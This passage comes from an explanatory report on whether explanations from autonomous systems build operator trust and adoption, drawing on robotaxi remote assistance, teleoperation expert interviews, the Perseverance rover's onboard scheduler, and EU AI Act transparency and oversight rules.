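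A low rate of requests would also be easy to misread, since it could mean either that a car drives well or that it doesn't detect its mistakes. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To judge that, the public would need to know how often remote assistants answer wrongly, how often the cars detect those errors, and how long the slowest answers take.

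Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he was working on legislation to regulate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### What should a vehicle send with its question?

The replies describe several ways for a vehicle to request help. A Motional vehicle sends context and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Zoox's staff can see what the vehicle detects and its planned actions. These designs show the agent more of the vehicle's world model and plan than the published wording of the Austin question did. They could also encourage agents to approve plausible mistakes, as people often did in the experiments on reliance. The companies don't report any tests of this.

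For the school bus, a better request might separate the evidence from the decision and make the consequences clear: "Stopped for a school bus. A stop arm appears to be out (90 per cent). If you answer 'signals off', the car will pass the bus." The agent could answer "signals on", "signals off" or "can't tell", and the car would stay where it was unless the answer was "signals off".

If reading a longer request added five seconds to each answer, the 50 agents in the earlier example could handle only 120 questions a minute instead of 150, and a surge would overwhelm them sooner. It would be better to reserve the extra detail for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, and to save agents' time by having the cars ask fewer trivial questions.

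Vehicles also need a safe fallback for when nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that an Aurora truck that gets no response should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human to take over within its permitted conditions. By that standard, a taxi waiting in a dark junction for permission to cross depends on its remote agent for more than "advice".

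## Do explanations make people more willing to deploy autonomous systems?

An operator may be willing to let an inspection robot run, but their employer may decide against buying another one, and a regulator may prohibit its use. An explanation could affect any of these decisions, but the experiments described so far have measured only the operator's.

| Decision | What would show that explanations changed it | Measured in these experiments? |
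|---|---|---|
| An operator lets the robot run | Fewer unnecessary aborts without more missed faults | Yes, mostly in simulations |
| An organisation buys or fields it | More robots bought, or more missions assigned to them | No |
| A regulator permits it | A permit granted or extended | No |

Even for operators, many measures are indirect, such as trust ratings or neglect tolerance. Researchers often connect explanations with adoption. Gavriilidis and colleagues state that a lack of transparency currently hinders the adoption of robots in industry, and Robb and colleagues expect that correcting overtrust and undertrust will increase adoption. Neither paper tested its claim, and Robb and colleagues surveyed members of the public who did not have the option of buying a robot.

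Explanations could still plausibly make companies more willing to deploy robots, because they might reduce unnecessary aborts, which can make a robot unprofitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot saves £100 on each completed inspection and each unnecessary abort costs £900. If operators needlessly abort 12 of every 100 inspections, the company loses £2,000 per 100 inspections. If explanations halve the number of aborts, it gains £4,000 instead and has a reason to buy the robot. But no field study has yet shown such a reduction.

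### What expert operators ask for

In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) asked 13 experts who already rely on remote machines why they trust them. Four worked in the nuclear field, three in underwater work, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. The interviews lasted 47 minutes on average.

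The researchers grouped the answers into requirements and scored each one. A requirement got 3 points for each participant who considered it essential, 2 for each who thought the system should have it, 1 for each who considered it desirable, and −3 for each who didn't want it. The researchers then divided each requirement's total by the number of participants.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Operators have an engineering understanding of what the system can and can't do | 2.54 |
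| Testing and training become gradually riskier and more realistic | 1.85 |
| Several camera views, some fixed and some movable | 1.77 |
| Warnings about faults, with their causes and effects | 1.77 |
| Many hours of practice on a system that seldom goes wrong | 1.54 |
| A fail-safe mode | 1.46 |
| Touch feedback on systems with a delay | 0.00 |
| A virtual-reality headset | −0.46 |
| Control through a virtual model of the scene | −0.54 |

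Only the engineering understanding scored above 2, the level the researchers treated as mandatory. One bomb disposal expert said it separates a user from a good user. The surgeons also wanted to know their system's limits, but were happy to leave the engineering to the supplier. They gave the highest score to safety checks by a reputable authority, so their trust depended partly on a regulator's or certifier's decision. The 2.54 includes the surgeons' answers, but excluding them would lower it only to 2.4.

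Louca and colleagues conclude that technical aids matter less to operators than training and other non-technical measures. That is true of newer aids such as headsets, but camera views and fault warnings both scored higher than hours of practice. The case for practice is still strong. A fault forced one underwater team to work with a two-second delay, and its operators could eventually replace components as usual without any new technical aid.

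The high score for fault warnings provides some support for explanations. A nuclear operator reported coming to trust the robots partly because their diagnostic tools gave reasons for the robots' actions. In an example from Louca and colleagues, a motor overheats because the operator is gripping too hard. An operator who is told this knows how to fix the problem, whereas one who gets only a temperature warning has to work it out.

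The operators controlled most of these machines directly, so they already knew the plan. The supervisor of an underwater vehicle that chooses its own route might rank explanations higher. The top requirement, an engineering understanding, suggests that operators want to understand the whole machine before a mission as well as individual actions during one. This doesn't count against explanations, since they can help someone gain that understanding.

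The scores are less precise than they look because the researchers judged from each conversation how much a requirement mattered, and scored it as zero if the participant never mentioned it. Everyone in the study also already used these machines. The interviews can't show why their employers bought the machines or what discouraged other people from using them.

### How Mars rover teams came to use onboard planning

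NASA's Perseverance rover provides much better evidence about adoption, because its team changed how they worked and recorded what happened. The rover's operators can't watch it in real time. They used to give every activity a fixed start time and plenty of time to finish. On an earlier rover, activities took an average of 28 per cent less time than predicted, so the rover often sat idle. Since 5 October 2023, software on Perseverance has adjusted the schedule automatically. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that it does so an average of 16 times a day.

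The team had already been using a similar scheduler on the ground since the landing in 2021. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, a tool that explains why this scheduler couldn't fit an activity into the day. The scheduler places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. Crosscheck works in two steps:

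1. It reruns the scheduler with shorter lists of activities, halving the range each time, to find the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits.
2. It works out when each constraint would allow the activity, then checks the constraints singly, in pairs, in threes and so on until it finds the smallest group that leaves no suitable time.

Suppose scientists want a 20-minute observation between 11:30 and 13:30, after a drive that ends at 13:15. Either constraint alone leaves enough time, but together they leave only 15 minutes. Crosscheck would report the conflict, and the scientists could then extend the window or move the drive. If the problem is a lack of energy, Crosscheck lists the activities that have used the most.

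In weekly test sessions, planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change, but some of its terms confused people without a background in scheduling. Agrawal and colleagues expected new users to need more training. The researchers didn't measure whether Crosscheck made anyone more willing to use the scheduler.

The later move to onboard planning involved extensive testing, training and expert support as well as explanations. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the software first controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. In a later test, it ran the rover for a whole Martian day. More than 150 staff took part in a seven-session course, and the team rehearsed for two weeks using a replica of the rover. For about six months after the software launched, an expert on it joined the planning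 shifts.

At first, the team also restricted the software to starting activities earlier or later, without changing their order. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich et al., 2025) says that these constraints took more development work but were worth it to build trust. They also reduced the software's benefits, so the team lifted them once operators had seen it work. The software can now reorder activities and add optional ones if there is enough time and energy.

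By 29 January 2025, the software had carried out 257 plans covering 429 Martian days, and anomalies had never forced the team to return to the old method. Of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since the change, 25 concerned the new system, and six of those involved activities that failed. Chien reports more than 400 plans and 700 Martian days as of December 2025. Unlike trust questionnaires, these records document a change in use.

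It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed. Waldram says trust was established once operators had got used to the constraints, developers had checked their models, and the mission was saving time and energy. Waldram doesn't list explanation tools, although they may have helped with the first two. The rover's power source is also declining, which gave the team a growing reason to save energy whether or not people liked the software. Individual planners couldn't choose the old method each morning, so the fact that the team didn't return to it doesn't show that every planner trusted the new one. Waldram and Connell also worked on the project, so they may be biased in its favour.

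Other missions show that teams will use a planner that explains little. According to JPL, which runs NASA's rovers, the operators of two earlier rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, used planning software called MAPGEN for most of their mission. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when MAPGEN failed to produce the plan a user wanted, it did not show why. The people who scheduled observations for Rosetta, a European comet probe, also had to work out for themselves why one didn't fit.

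An organisation may also accept one kind of autonomy and reject another. In 2007, engineers proposed equipping the earlier rovers with an onboard scheduler and software to pick targets for observation. NASA's rover programme approved the targeting software, which began work in 2010, but not the scheduler. A badly chosen target wastes an observation, while a bad schedule could drain the battery, so risk may have mattered more than any difference in how well the two systems could explain their decisions.

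Connell and colleagues say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) found something similar in interviews with staff from two Mars missions. Both missions had created new roles months after operations began because scientists and engineers needed to communicate better about resources, constraints and the purpose of each planned activity. Operators may therefore need colleagues to explain what they want from the robot as much as they need explanations from the robot itself.

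### Offshore and military robots

The offshore evidence is much weaker. Robb and colleagues worked with the energy company TotalEnergies and developed a chat interface for remote inspection robots. They say trust was recognised as key to acceptance of these robots, which suggests the industry takes the problem seriously. They don't report that the company bought more robots or sent them on more inspections because of the interface.

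Military research has the same gap. The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues measured whether people accepted a suggested route, not whether an army would field the vehicles. An armed force might also reject a robot that its operators trust, for example because it is too expensive or its radio signals are too easy to detect.

A company with several similar sites could test the claim more directly. It could introduce the same robot and training at every site, add explanations at half of them, and count how many inspections each site assigned to the robot a year later. It would also have to record failures, since more use of a faulty robot wouldn't be a success.

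### What do the rules ask for?

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary engineering standard, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups of people. For users, including operators, the lower levels cover written information and training. Higher levels add answers to questions such as "Why did you just do that?" and "What would you do if this happened?", and the highest adds continuous explanations suited to the user's needs. For incident investigators, the levels cover the records a system keeps. The standard doesn't require every robot to reach a particular level, but a buyer can write one into a contract.

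BSI Flex 1887, British guidance on the human factors of remote vehicle operation, is also voluntary. It covers operators and their working conditions, so a vehicle that gives good explanations could still fail to meet it.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act will be legally binding for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires makers to design a system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its capabilities, limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies, remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This is close to what Louca and colleagues' operators wanted. Neither article requires a robot to give a reason for every action.

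The EU postponed these rules in July 2026 and changed which robots they cover. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Type of system | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in gas or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
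| Machinery, which includes many industrial robots | Not directly; similar rules are to come under machinery law |
| Cars, aircraft and ship equipment | Not directly; separate laws for each sector apply |
| Robots used only for military purposes | Never |

The direct rules therefore don't cover most of the robots in these studies. An inspection robot at a gas plant usually counts as machinery, a driverless taxi falls under vehicle law, and a navy's mine-hunting vehicle is exempt.

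The change for machinery is the most disputed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change as moving the protection rather than dropping it, because the European Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to do this, which leaves workers' protection uncertain in the meantime. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

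EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act until the new rules arrive. But by October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development. Ståhl and Romani add that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

### Can explanations replace reliability data, testing and training?

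Explanations don't show buyers how often a robot fails. A robot that correctly explains every failure may still fail on one mission in 20. The AI Act accordingly requires testing and an appropriate level of accuracy separately from transparency. The US dispute over remote assistance for driverless taxis is also partly about missing figures.

Explanations can't replace training either, because operators often need to know how the whole system works to understand one message. Explanations may even increase the training needed, as Crosscheck's unfamiliar terms did.

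However, reliability data also have limits. Perseverance's software ran for 700 Martian days without losing the rover. If the risk was the same each day, that record rules out only a daily risk above about 0.43 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that level of risk, the rover would have a 78 per cent chance of being lost within a year. The team therefore needed other reasons to think the software was safe, and before the launch they had no such record.

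Some of those reasons came from examining how the software works. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how engineers proved that the scheduler would always finish its calculation, then tested individual functions and replayed old plans from about 500 days of normal operations. They can also rerun the scheduling code from the conditions the rover recorded to see each step behind a decision. This explanation is faithful because it repeats the actual calculation.

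An explanation can also make reliability data more useful. Suppose an underwater vehicle fails on ten of 1,000 missions, a rate of 1 per cent, and reports strong currents as the cause each time. If the logs confirm that all ten failures were among the 50 missions in strong currents, the failure rate was 20 per cent on those missions and zero on the other 950. A company could then deploy the vehicle in calm water with more confidence and keep it out of strong currents. The company could use the explanation to decide which condition to examine, but it would still need data from the 1,000 missions to check it.
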